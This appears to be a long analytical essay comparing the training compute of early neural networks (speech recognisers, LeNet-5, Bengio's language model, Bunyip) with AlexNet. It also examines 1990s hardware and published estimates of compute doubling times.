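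They avoided the 18 months by using faster software and shortening the training. They began with large steps on only part of the data, then used more data and smaller steps in later passes. *Using MLP features in SRI's conversational speech recognition system* (Zhu, Stolcke and colleagues, 2005) had presented these techniques the year before. If the shortened training required as much computation as two to four full passes, each network took 3.5 to 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly a tenth of AlexNet's total.

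All four networks together would come to between 1.4 and 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, within a factor of about three of AlexNet. Comparing single networks is fairer, because the winning ImageNet entry averaged seven. The training that Stolcke and colleagues avoided, eight full passes for all four networks, would have been enormous for 2004. It would have taken 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet. Spread over 18 months, that is 12 billion operations per second, close to the peak speed of one 3.4 GHz Xeon, the processor that ran the finished recogniser.

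The networks reduced the word error rate on the evaluation set from 20.3% to 18.3%. They did this by giving a conventional recogniser their outputs as extra information about the sound. This may be one reason such large networks attracted little attention outside speech research.

The compute estimate for a second group of speech networks is easier to check against the hardware. Frankel, Magimai-Doss and colleagues trained eight networks for a 2006 summer workshop to recognise how a speaker forms each sound, for example whether the lips are rounded (*Articulatory Feature Classifiers Trained on 2000 hours of Telephone Speech*, 2007). The largest had 351 inputs, 2,400 hidden units and 23 outputs, or about 900,000 connections. The training set was 1,776 hours of speech with a frame every 10 milliseconds, so one pass covered 639 million examples and took 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

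Çetin, Kantor and colleagues (2007) report in *An Articulatory Feature-Based Tandem Approach and Factored Observation Modeling* that training each network took around ten days on a 2.2 GHz Sun server with highly optimised software. That server model had four processors, with a combined peak of 35 billion FLOP/s if they had one core each, or 70 billion if they had two. Five or six passes through the training data would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the server would have had to average 23 billion FLOP/s to finish in ten days. That is a third to two-thirds of the peak, which is high but possible for well-tuned code. Twenty passes would have taken more than ten days even at peak speed.

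These networks were small for the amount of data. At Ellis and Morgan's ratio of 25 examples per parameter, 639 million examples could have supported a network with about 25 million weights, and training it would have taken nearly 30 times as much compute. Frankel and colleagues used about 1,000 examples per parameter for their largest network. In speech, unlike image recognition, labelled data had by then outgrown the networks that researchers were training.

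### Language models and graphics processors

Outside speech recognition, one of the largest experiments of the early 2000s trained a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) gave each word in the vocabulary a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which the network learned along with its other weights. To predict a word, the network looked up the vectors of the preceding words, passed them through a hidden layer and calculated a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

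Here a count of parameters would make the compute estimate too high, whereas for convolutional networks it makes it too low. The table of feature vectors is large, but each prediction uses only the few rows for the words in view. For a vocabulary of $V$ words, $h$ hidden units, $m$ numbers per word and $n-1$ preceding words, the number of weights in use for each prediction is

$$V(1+h) + h\,(1+(n-1)m)$$

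The largest experiment used a vocabulary of nearly 18,000 words, 60 hidden units and five preceding words with 100 numbers each. That makes about 1.1 million active weights, out of 2.9 million parameters in total. Almost all of the active weights lead to the output layer, which Bengio and colleagues identified as the main computational bottleneck. Five passes through 14 million words of news text took

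$$6 \times 1.1 \times 10^{6} \times 1.4 \times 10^{7} \times 5 \approx 5 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about a thousandth of AlexNet's total.

The run used 40 processors for about three weeks and averaged only 6 or 7 million FLOP/s per processor, slower than the single processor that trained LeNet-5. Communication between the processors is the likely reason. The predicted probabilities must add up to one, so processors that share the output layer have to exchange results for every word of the text. In an earlier version of the program for another kind of parallel computer, the processors spent most of their time waiting to write to the shared memory. Estimating training compute from the hardware at 30% utilisation would give a figure about a hundred times too high for this run, compared with ten times too high for LeNet-5.

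Graphics processors came into use for large networks a few years later. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used them to train deep belief networks. These have several layers that learn one at a time, without labels, to represent the patterns in the layer below. Training a four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day, compared with several weeks on an ordinary processor. For large networks, training ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor.

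The estimate for this network has to be based on the hardware. A leading graphics card of the time had a peak speed of about 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, so it could do about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations in a day. A utilisation of 10% to 50% gives 8 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, with 2 × 10¹⁶ as a middle value. The speed of the ordinary processor is a weak check on this estimate. If it was 70 times slower than the graphics card, the middle value implies that it averaged about 3 billion FLOP/s, which is credible for a dual-core machine.

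Raina and colleagues' network had more parameters than AlexNet but took perhaps a twenty-fifth of the compute to train. They built it to show how fast such training could be, so its size is weak evidence of how well a network of that kind could perform. AlexNet may not have been the largest network of 2012, since Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained one on 16,000 processor cores for three days in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012).

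### Which gap to use

The table lists the networks by date. The uncertainty is the factor by which each estimate could be too high or too low.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty (factor) | AlexNet's compute as a multiple | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, child's speech | 1987 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 | 16 million | 7.2 |
| ALVINN | 1989 | 10¹⁰ | 2 | 45 million | 7.7 |
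| Zip-code reader | 1989 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 | 7 million | 6.9 |
| TD-Gammon | early 1990s | 10¹³ | 5 | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹² | under 2 | 190,000 | 5.3 |
| ICSI speech network, 4,000 units | 1998 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 700 | 2.8 |
| ICSI speech network, 8,000 units | 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Bengio and colleagues' language model | 2003 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Telephone speech, one of four networks | 2004 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
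| Frankel and colleagues' largest network | 2006 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Raina and colleagues' deep belief network | 2009 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 | 25 | 1.4 |

The gap in training compute between the 1990s and AlexNet can be put anywhere from a factor of about 100 to several million, so the choice of figure should depend on the purpose of the comparison. This range is far wider than the uncertainty in any of the counts.

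AlexNet had the same broad design as the zip-code reader and LeNet-5 but took five to seven orders of magnitude more compute to train. These early convolutional networks are the right comparison for how much compute was added to a design before it succeeded. The speech networks are not, because they had a single hidden layer and no convolution.

Nobody surveyed how much compute the typical neural network of the 1990s used, but NETtalk, the zip-code reader and LeNet-5 are a reasonable guide to what an ordinary researcher could try. Each trained for a few days on one computer of a kind that many laboratories owned. On that basis, the gap in training compute between a typical network and AlexNet was about seven orders of magnitude around 1989 and at least five around 1998. These are the relevant figures for judging how quickly the field as a whole could learn from its experiments, since most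 groups had no special hardware and could not reserve a machine for three weeks.

Hanson's objection to Moravec concerned the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher, so the relevant comparison is with the largest experiments. By this measure, the gap to AlexNet was a factor of about 100 in 1998 and about 10 in 2004. Both figures are upper limits, because someone may have trained a larger network that has since been forgotten. Gaps this small make it much harder to argue that AlexNet's compute was unimaginable before graphics processors.

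A group in 1998 may still have been unable to spend 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on recognising photographs. A wide, fully connected layer amounts to one large matrix multiplication, which is easy to spread over parallel hardware, whereas a convolutional network takes more programming effort to run efficiently. The speech group also got its 32 million labels by running a program over existing transcripts, while people had to label ImageNet's photographs by hand.

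## What the computers of the time could have trained

The famous networks of the 1980s and 1990s used only a small part of the compute that existed. In 1989, IBM's GF11 trained NETtalk at 3.8 billion FLOP/s. At that speed, the arithmetic to train that year's zip-code reader would have taken 17 seconds instead of three days, and the arithmetic to train LeNet-5, published nine years later, would have taken 11 minutes. If machines of the 1990s could also have supplied AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slow hardware is at most part of the reason that AlexNet did not appear until 2012.

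### NETtalk as a speed test

Much of the evidence on fast machines comes from NETtalk, which computer designers adopted as a standard speed test. They reported speeds in millions of connection updates per second (MCUPS). Each update took 4.23 FLOP in the version of NETtalk they used and about six in most other networks.

*Network learning on the connection machine* (Blelloch and Rosenberg, 1987) reports that its program could train networks with up to 16 million connections on the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 very simple processors. The program gave each weight its own processor. NETtalk has fewer than 16,000 weights, so it used only a quarter of the processors and ran at 2.6 MCUPS. Larger networks could use all the processors and reached 13 MCUPS. The machine could hold a quarter as many weights as AlexNet has, but it was far too slow to train them on as much data. A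 network with 16 million connections would have needed over a second for each example, and 17 days for one pass through a training set as large as AlexNet's.

Warp, a computer from Carnegie Mellon University, had only ten processors, but each could do 10 million FLOP/s. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, first split the network among the processors. Training was faster when they gave nine processors different training examples and left the tenth to update the weights. This version ran NETtalk at 17 MCUPS, or about 70% of the machine's peak speed. General Electric sold Warp for about $350,000.

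Pomerleau and colleagues also used Warp in their self-driving vehicle research, to train a road-following network with 105,084 connections. They made 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated images. That required roughly 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP, half of LeNet-5's total and over a hundred times the total for the ALVINN network that Pomerleau described a year later. The training took about 3.5 hours of computing, so they could run it overnight.

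The 40 MCUPS reported for the second Connection Machine, the CM-2, is an estimate for a full machine with 65,536 processors. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues calculated it in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, where they measured 2.5 MCUPS on a machine with 4,096 processors. The GF11's speed of 901 MCUPS was measured. At that speed, the whole training run for NETtalk would take just over five seconds, compared with 2.8 days on a VAX.

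### Machines built for neural networks

Few researchers could use an experimental IBM supercomputer, and some groups built their own hardware instead. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, which trained the large speech networks of 1998, had a Ring Array Processor by the early 1990s. The machine linked signal-processing chips in a ring, four to a board, and a 40-chip version reached 106 MCUPS.

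Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues described the Ring Array Processor as an everyday research tool in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*. They had used it for training studies that would have taken over a century on a SPARCstation 2, a common workstation. They rated the SPARCstation at 2 million FLOP/s, so a century of its time is about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. This is a rare record of the compute used for a whole series of experiments. That amount is about 1% of AlexNet's total, but as much as the institute's largest speech network took in a single run in 1998.

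The institute and the University of California then designed a chip and put it on SPERT-II, a card that plugged into a Sun workstation. Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, in *SPERT-II*, tested the card on a speech network with 4,000 hidden units. It reached 78.7 MCUPS, compared with 4.18 for a mid-range Sun workstation and 17.2 for a high-end IBM one. The 8,000-unit speech network of 1998 trained at about 460 MCUPS, the speed of about six of these cards. Much of SPERT-II's speed came from 16-bit whole-number arithmetic, which earlier studies had found to train networks about as well as 32-bit floating point. But the card was less than five times as fast as the IBM workstation, and workstations improved every year.

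MUSIC, a 60-processor machine at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, reached 247 MCUPS. Müller, Kocheisen and Gunzinger calculated in *High Performance Neural Net Simulation on a Multiprocessor System with "Intelligent" Communication* that MUSIC would take less than a week to do a year of workstation computing. A C program for MUSIC took twice as long to write as its workstation version and ran 60 times faster. A version written in the processor's own instructions ran 240 times faster but took eight times as long to write.

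The best-known commercial machine was CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions. Each chip had 64 small processors. The launch notice, *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System* (Haynes, 1991), gave a price of $55,000 for a four-chip system and promised over 1,000 MCUPS and NETtalk training in six seconds, compared with more than four hours on a workstation. Later slides from Adaptive Solutions put the speed on NETtalk at 1,067 MCUPS. If that is right, CNAPS did about 400 times as many updates per dollar as Warp had three years earlier, although at lower precision. McCartor's *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip* gives a simulated speed of 2,379 MCUPS for eight chips.

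Mitsubishi Electric and Sharp were developing readers for Japanese characters based on the CNAPS design. Wider demand seems to have been weak. Two years after the launch, Tech Monitor reported that the maker of CNAPS had brought out a one-chip version for $35,000. By then the company was advertising CNAPS as a cheap parallel computer, because neural networks had become less fashionable.

### AlexNet's training time on older machines

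AlexNet has 724 million connections and processed 108 million examples in training, which makes 7.8 × 10¹⁶ connection updates. Dividing this by a machine's speed gives the time the machine would have needed for the same training. The MCUPS speeds of the last two machines are converted from FLOP/s.

| Machine | Year | Speed (MCUPS) | Price | Time for AlexNet's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260, on the zip-code reader | 1989 | 0.042 | | 60,000 years |
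| R10000 processor, on LeNet-5 | 1998 | 1.6–2.4 | | 1,050–1,600 years |
| Connection Machine CM-1 | 1987 | 13 | | 190 years |
| Warp | 1988 | 17 | $350,000 | 145 years |
| SPERT-II, one card | mid-1990s | 78.7 | | 31 years |
| Ring Array Processor, 40 chips | early 1990s | 106 | | 23 years |
| MUSIC | 1993 | 247 | | 10 years |
| GF11, 356 processors | 1989 | 901 | | 2.7 years |
| CNAPS, four chips | 1991 | 1,067 | $55,000 | 2.3 years |
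| Bunyip cluster | 2000 | 25,000 | $150,913 | 36 days |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 180,000 | $55 million | 5 days |

The times for machines tested on NETtalk should be about 40% longer, because AlexNet needs more operations per update. Better software would have shortened the R10000's time, but even at about 30% of peak speed, which AlexNet achieved on its graphics processors, instead of LeNet-5's 3%, the R10000 would have needed about 120 years. An ordinary laboratory computer of the 1990s therefore could not have trained AlexNet in a practical amount of time, however good its software.

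Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories from over 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, the kind used in ordinary computers. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, it was the first computer to reach a trillion FLOP/s and led the list of the world's fastest supercomputers for three years. The list ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations, which ASCI Red ran at 1.068 trillion FLOP/s.

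Linpack suits parallel computers unusually well, so a neural network would probably have run more slowly. Müller and colleagues list the share of peak speed that several machines achieved in training, from 54% for the GF11 to under 10% for the NEC SX-3, a Japanese supercomputer. At a tenth of its Linpack speed, ASCI Red would have taken 51 days to train AlexNet.

Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists the Linpack speeds of earlier record holders. On the same assumption, that training runs at a tenth of the Linpack speed, AlexNet would have taken 57 years on the fastest machine of 1990, 2.5 years on that of 1992 and a little over six months on that of 1994. The world's fastest computer could therefore have done the arithmetic for one training run in a practical length of time from around 1993 or 1994.

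Bunyip, a cluster of Pentium III computers running Linux, is better evidence than any Linpack result because it trained a large neural network. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), which describes work from 2000, reports a run of 57 hours at 152 billion FLOP/s, or 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is six times as much as the largest speech network of 1998 used, and it reduced the gap between AlexNet and the largest earlier network to a factor of 15. The cluster cost $150,913, which a well-funded laboratory could have afforded.

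### Memory and communication

The times in the table cover only arithmetic, and several of the machines could not have held AlexNet in memory. Each GF11 processor stored its own copy of the network and the current and previous change to every weight. Witbrock and Zagha therefore limited the network's size to a third of each processor's memory, or about 175,000 weights. LeNet-5 would have fit, but AlexNet has 350 times as many weights as the limit allows.

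CNAPS had a similar limit, with 4 kilobytes of memory per processor. Eight chips could hold about a million 16-bit weights, and McCartor's test network, with 956,000, nearly filled them. The system could have more memory outside the chips, but data had to pass through a connection only 8 bits wide. SPERT-II had 8 megabytes of memory, enough for at most 4 million weights.

A smaller design might have avoided some of this. AlexNet's convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with only 2.3 million parameters, which would take up less than 5 megabytes at 16 bits each. Nearly all the other parameters are in the fully connected layers. A designer in the 1990s could have made those layers much smaller, though this might have reduced accuracy somewhat.

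ASCI Red had 594 gigabytes of memory, divided among more than 4,500 nodes with 128 megabytes each. AlexNet's parameters take up 244 megabytes at 32 bits each, so no node could have held a full copy, and a program would have had to spread the fully connected layers over several nodes. The machine's two one-terabyte disk systems could easily have held the 1.2 million photographs, which need about 236 gigabytes at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours.

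Communication between the nodes would have been the harder problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues updated AlexNet's weights after every 128 images. ASCI Red, at its Linpack speed, could do the arithmetic for 128 images in about half a second. But it had 35 nodes for each image in the batch, so groups of nodes would have had to share the work on each image and exchange results at every layer. The nodes would also have had to exchange the weight changes. Sending all 61 million changes over one link, at its peak of 400 megabytes per second, takes 0.6 seconds, longer than the arithmetic.

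The simple solution is a larger batch. With one image per node, the arithmetic for each update would take 18 seconds, and exchanging weight changes would add little to that. But in 90 passes through the training images, the network would get 24,000 updates instead of 844,000.

### The cost of larger batches

A network may need more passes if its weights are updated less often, so a higher speed in MCUPS doesn't always make learning proportionally faster. With frequent updates, NETtalk can learn its task in 10 passes. The GF11 updated the weights only once per pass, so it would make 10 updates in that time, and Witbrock and Zagha thought that was unlikely to be enough. The GF11 was over eight times as fast as the Ring Array Processor in MCUPS, but the Ring Array Processor updated its weights after every example. Kohn and colleagues had chosen this method because it greatly shortens training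 on large sets with many similar examples. Müller and colleagues also found that frequent updates made training significantly faster in many cases.

But the penalty depends on the task. When Witbrock trained recurrent networks on speech, training tended to get stuck at a certain error level with frequent updates, but not with one update per pass. Those networks still needed around 10,000 passes. A group that tried to train AlexNet on a 1990s supercomputer would have had to find the best batch size by experiment.

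The same caveat applies to Bunyip's speed, because communication between its computers was slow and its program added up the weight changes over the whole training set before each update. Trained this way, AlexNet would have received only 90 updates in its 90 passes, far too few to learn much. Smaller batches would have required more communication and lowered the speed, so the 36 days in the table is a minimum, and the real time could have been several times longer.

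### Price, access and repeated runs

ASCI Red cost $55 million, or about $50,000 a day over the three years it led the TOP500 list, excluding electricity and staff. One training run would have cost $250,000 at full Linpack speed, or $2.5 million at a tenth of that speed. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two gaming graphics cards.

Getting 51 days on ASCI Red would have taken more than money. The US Department of Energy paid for the machine to run simulations for maintaining the country's nuclear weapons without testing them. It could also do unclassified work, but a 51-day run would have occupied the whole machine for a seventh of a year. Breakdowns would have been a smaller obstacle. Mattson and Henry give a target of more than 50 hours between failures for a single program, so the run might have failed about two dozen times. The nodes could save their memory to disk in about five minutes,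 so a program that did this regularly would have lost little work.

One training run would not have been enough. The winning ImageNet entry combined seven networks and took at least 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which ASCI Red would have needed 36 days to perform at its Linpack speed, or a year at a tenth of that speed. This excludes failed and exploratory runs, and slow hardware is a problem mainly because it limits how many of those a researcher can do. At six days per run, a researcher in 2012 could train about 60 networks of AlexNet's size in a year on one desktop computer, while the owners of Bunyip could have trained ten at most.

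Researchers can do much of their experimenting on smaller networks, so the number of full-sized runs somewhat overstates the difficulty. The speech researchers in Berkeley did this, enlarging their networks as the results improved. Nobody had comparable results for photographs in the 1990s. A group that wanted to train AlexNet in 1997 would have had to request weeks of time on the world's fastest computer before it could show that a large convolutional network was worth the expense. By 2000 it could have bought a cluster instead, but it would still have needed a month or more to test each full-sized design.

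## How fast training compute grew before and after 2010

AlexNet took about 190,000 times as much training compute as LeNet-5 had taken 14 years earlier. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because laboratories replaced their computers with faster ones every few years. How much would have happened anyway depends on the usual rate of growth before AlexNet. Using lists of well-known AI systems, OpenAI and Epoch AI both estimated that training compute doubled about every two years until around 2010 and several times faster afterwards. The evidence for the early rate is thin, and it leaves out the largest networks of the time.

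### How to fit a doubling time

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises along a straight line. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and look for the line that fits best:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $t$ is the date in years and $b$ is the slope in orders of magnitude per year. The usual method picks the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. One doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time in months is

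$$T = \frac{12 \times 0.301}{b} \approx \frac{3.6}{b}$$

A slope of 0.2 means a doubling time of 18 months, and a slope of 0.6 means 6 months. When the slope is small, rounding it can noticeably change the doubling time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the slope before 2010 as 0.2 and the doubling time as 21.3 months, which corresponds to a slope of 0.17. The paper's conclusion gives 18 months instead, probably because someone calculated it from the rounded slope.

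Errors in individual compute estimates have little effect on the trend, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves its point by only 0.3 orders of magnitude on a plot that spans ten or more. The choice of systems matters more. If the famous networks of the 1990s were small for their time and those of the 2010s were large, a line fitted to them will overstate how fast compute grew across the field.

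### OpenAI's two analyses

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time of compute in the largest training runs since 2012 at 3.4 months. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold in that period, whereas doubling every two years, the rate OpenAI used for Moore's law, would have given a 7-fold increase. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quoted a version of the text that instead gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and uses 18 months for Moore's law.

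The analysis covered 15 systems. OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. Where possible, OpenAI counted operations. Otherwise, it estimated compute from the hardware and training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

The 300,000-fold increase runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, so the headline figure can be calculated from the two ends of the graph. It therefore depends on AlphaGo Zero's total, which is in doubt. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but a list by Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The lower figure probably leaves out most of the games the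 program played to produce its training examples. With that figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months.

The largest training runs grew very fast in these years, whichever figure is right. Epoch AI lists Google's translation system of September 2016 at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet used four years earlier, equivalent to doubling every 3.5 months.

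OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most of the training runs it examined from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and the large runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, specialised chips and methods that could use many more processors made even larger runs possible.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Sevilla and colleagues count ten of them. The extended version gives a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. OpenAI considered the older estimates reliable only to an order of magnitude, because many papers leave out details of the computers used. It also typically assumed that ordinary processors reach 17% of their peak speed, nearly six times the share that LeNet-5 achieved.

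OpenAI also noted that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the trend. But the data covers about ten systems over half a century, so a slump of a few years could easily fall between two data points.

### Sevilla and colleagues' larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if it learned from data, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also had to be notable in at least one way, such as having more than 1,000 citations, being historically important or being in significant use. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect citations. They then dropped five systems that used far less compute than others from about the same time.

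They obtained their intervals by resampling. They drew a new list at random from the list of systems, allowing repeats, and multiplied each compute total by a random number between a half and two to represent errors in the estimates. They then fitted a line to the result and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the doubling times.

| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
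|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17–29 |
| 1952 to 2011, all | 26 | 19.6 | 16–25 |
| 1952 to 2009, record-setters only | 10 | 19.9 | 14–30 |
| 2010 to 2022, all | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012 to 2022, all | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |
| September 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 | 8–17 |

The intervals for growth before and after 2010 are far apart, so sampling chance does not explain the change of pace in this sample. Placing the break in 2012 instead of 2010 makes little difference. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because much of what people associate with AlexNet came before it. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors by 2006, and networks about as deep as AlexNet had set records in digit recognition by 2010. Speech researchers adopted deep networks between 2009 and early 2012.

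Epoch AI's list of systems supports the earlier date. A language model from 2010 and a group of digit-reading networks from 2011 each took about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ninth of AlexNet's total. The network that Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained on 16,000 processor cores is listed at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and dated July 2012, which puts it slightly above AlexNet in the same year. AlexNet was therefore near the top of a range that other networks had already reached.

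### Networks far above the early trend

The sample contains 19 systems over 58 years, or about one every three years. Ten of the 19 set a record for training compute within the sample when they appeared, which is another sign that the sample is sparse. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to make the early doubling time slightly longer, because it would add small experiments, and more of those survive from recent decades. They worked mainly from academic papers and had less information about commercial systems.

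The omission of well-equipped but less famous projects is a bigger problem. Sevilla and colleagues cite neither Robinson and colleagues' nor Stolcke and colleagues' work on speech recognition, so the large speech networks are almost certainly missing from the sample. Comparing those networks with the fitted line shows how unusual they were. The line runs from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, and these endpoints determine its value in every year between.

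| Network | Year | Early trend line (FLOP) | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, child's speech | 1987 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| ALVINN | 1989 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 0.15 |
| Zip-code reader | 1989 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| TD-Gammon | early 1990s | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 50 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1 |
| ICSI speech network, 4,000 units | 1998 | 2 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 300 |
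| ICSI speech network, 8,000 units | 1998 | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000 |
| Network trained on the Bunyip cluster | 2000 | 5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 6,000 |
| Bengio and colleagues' language model | 2003 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |
| Telephone speech, one of four networks | 2004 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000 |
| Frankel and colleagues' largest network | 2006 | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 400 |
| Raina and colleagues' deep belief network | 2009 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 120 |
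| AlexNet | 2012 | 6 × 10¹⁴ (extended) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 800 |

NETtalk, the zip-code reader and LeNet-5 fall almost exactly on the trend line. The match is closer than the rounded figures justify, and some of these networks may have been used to fit the line. Still, the match supports using them as a guide to what an ordinary researcher could try. The speech networks and the Bunyip network lie two and a half to four orders of magnitude above the line, and AlexNet does not stand out compared with them.

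Adding the large networks to the sample changes the slope less than one might expect. When new points join a fit, the slope changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\, r_i}{\sum (t - \bar t)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the height of each new point above the old line, $\bar t$ is the average date of all the points, and the sum in the denominator covers old and new points alike. Suppose the dates of the 19 systems are spread evenly from 1952 to 2009, and add five networks: the two from ICSI in 1998, the Bunyip network, one telephone-speech network and Frankel and colleagues' largest. They lie 2.5 to 3.8 orders of magnitude above the line, but their dates are fairly close together, so they mostly lift the line instead of tilting it. The slope rises by 0.034 orders of magnitude per year, and the doubling time falls from 21 months to about 18, which is within the original interval.

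The height of the line is much less certain. Including the five networks makes it 13 times higher in 1998 and 40 times higher when extended to September 2012, which would put AlexNet about 20 times above the trend instead of 800. The original line underestimates the compute used by the best-equipped groups, but the higher line overestimates it for ordinary networks, because the five were included only for their size.

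The largest known runs grew at a different pace from typical ones. The speech networks that Witbrock helped to train in the 1980s took roughly 5 × 10¹² FLOP, and the 8,000-unit network of 1998 took a thousand times as much. Compute therefore doubled about once a year, the same rate that Moravec gave for the computing power available to AI programs in the 1990s. From the Bunyip run of 2000 to AlexNet 12 years later, it grew only 15-fold, or one doubling every three years. These figures suggest that the largest runs grew slowly after 2000 even though computers kept improving, and that AlexNet used less compute than it would have if the growth of the 1990s had continued. However, so few runs cannot establish a trend, and larger ones from those years may be missing.

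### From LeNet-5 to AlexNet

LeNet-5 lies on the early trend, so it is a fair starting point for estimating how much of the gap in training compute between it and AlexNet was ordinary growth. At one doubling every 21.3 months, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 220 in the nearly 14 years between the two networks. The remaining factor of about 850 is growth beyond that trend.

This division depends on the doubling time. At 17 months, the lower end of Sevilla and colleagues' interval, the trend accounts for a factor of about 870 and leaves a factor of 220 unaccounted for. At 29 months, the upper end, it accounts for a factor of 50 and leaves 3,700. On a logarithmic scale, the trend covers between a third and just over half of the gap.

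The machines and training times show what the factor of 850 consists of.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2–3 days | 5–6 days | 2.2 |
| Number of chips | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 400 million | 1.58 trillion | 4,000 |
| Utilisation | 3% | 31% | 11 |
| All together | | | 190,000 |

The peak speed of a chip grew 4,000-fold, 18 times more than expected from the trend. That factor of 18 is roughly the gain from moving to graphics processors. Higher utilisation contributed another factor of 11, and the second card and the longer run together contributed a factor of about 4.

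Utilisation differs from the other factors because it depended partly on software. In 1998, a program tuned to the processor, as Krizhevsky's later was, could have recovered some of the factor of 11 without new hardware. AlexNet's larger layers also made high utilisation easier.

The jump in training compute to AlexNet came largely from a better kind of chip and a program that used it well. More hardware per run, which was the main cause of growth after 2012 in OpenAI's account, played almost no part. Laboratories only later started to use hundreds and then thousands of chips together.

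The same division gives a different answer if it starts from the 8,000-unit speech network. AlexNet took only about 100 times as much compute as that network, less than half of the 220-fold increase that the early trend predicts for the period, so there is no excess over the trend to explain. Together, the two comparisons are evidence both for and against the compute-bottleneck thesis, because convolutional networks did get an exceptional amount of extra compute by 2012, but the field as a whole had been able to supply much of it for over a decade.

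### The disputed trend for very large systems

Sevilla and colleagues thought a second trend began in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They estimated that a small group of systems from large companies used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest. This group's compute then doubled about every 10 months, while that of ordinary systems doubled every 5 to 6 months. The researchers suggested that companies had become willing to spend much more on a few flagship projects.

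They said that they first picked out the very large systems by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced that choice. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time only from 10 to 12 months, but this is a weak test, because any rule that separates the highest points from the others will produce two trends. They also acknowledged that there might be a single trend, with a doubling time of about 4 months until the end of 2017 and 5 months after that.

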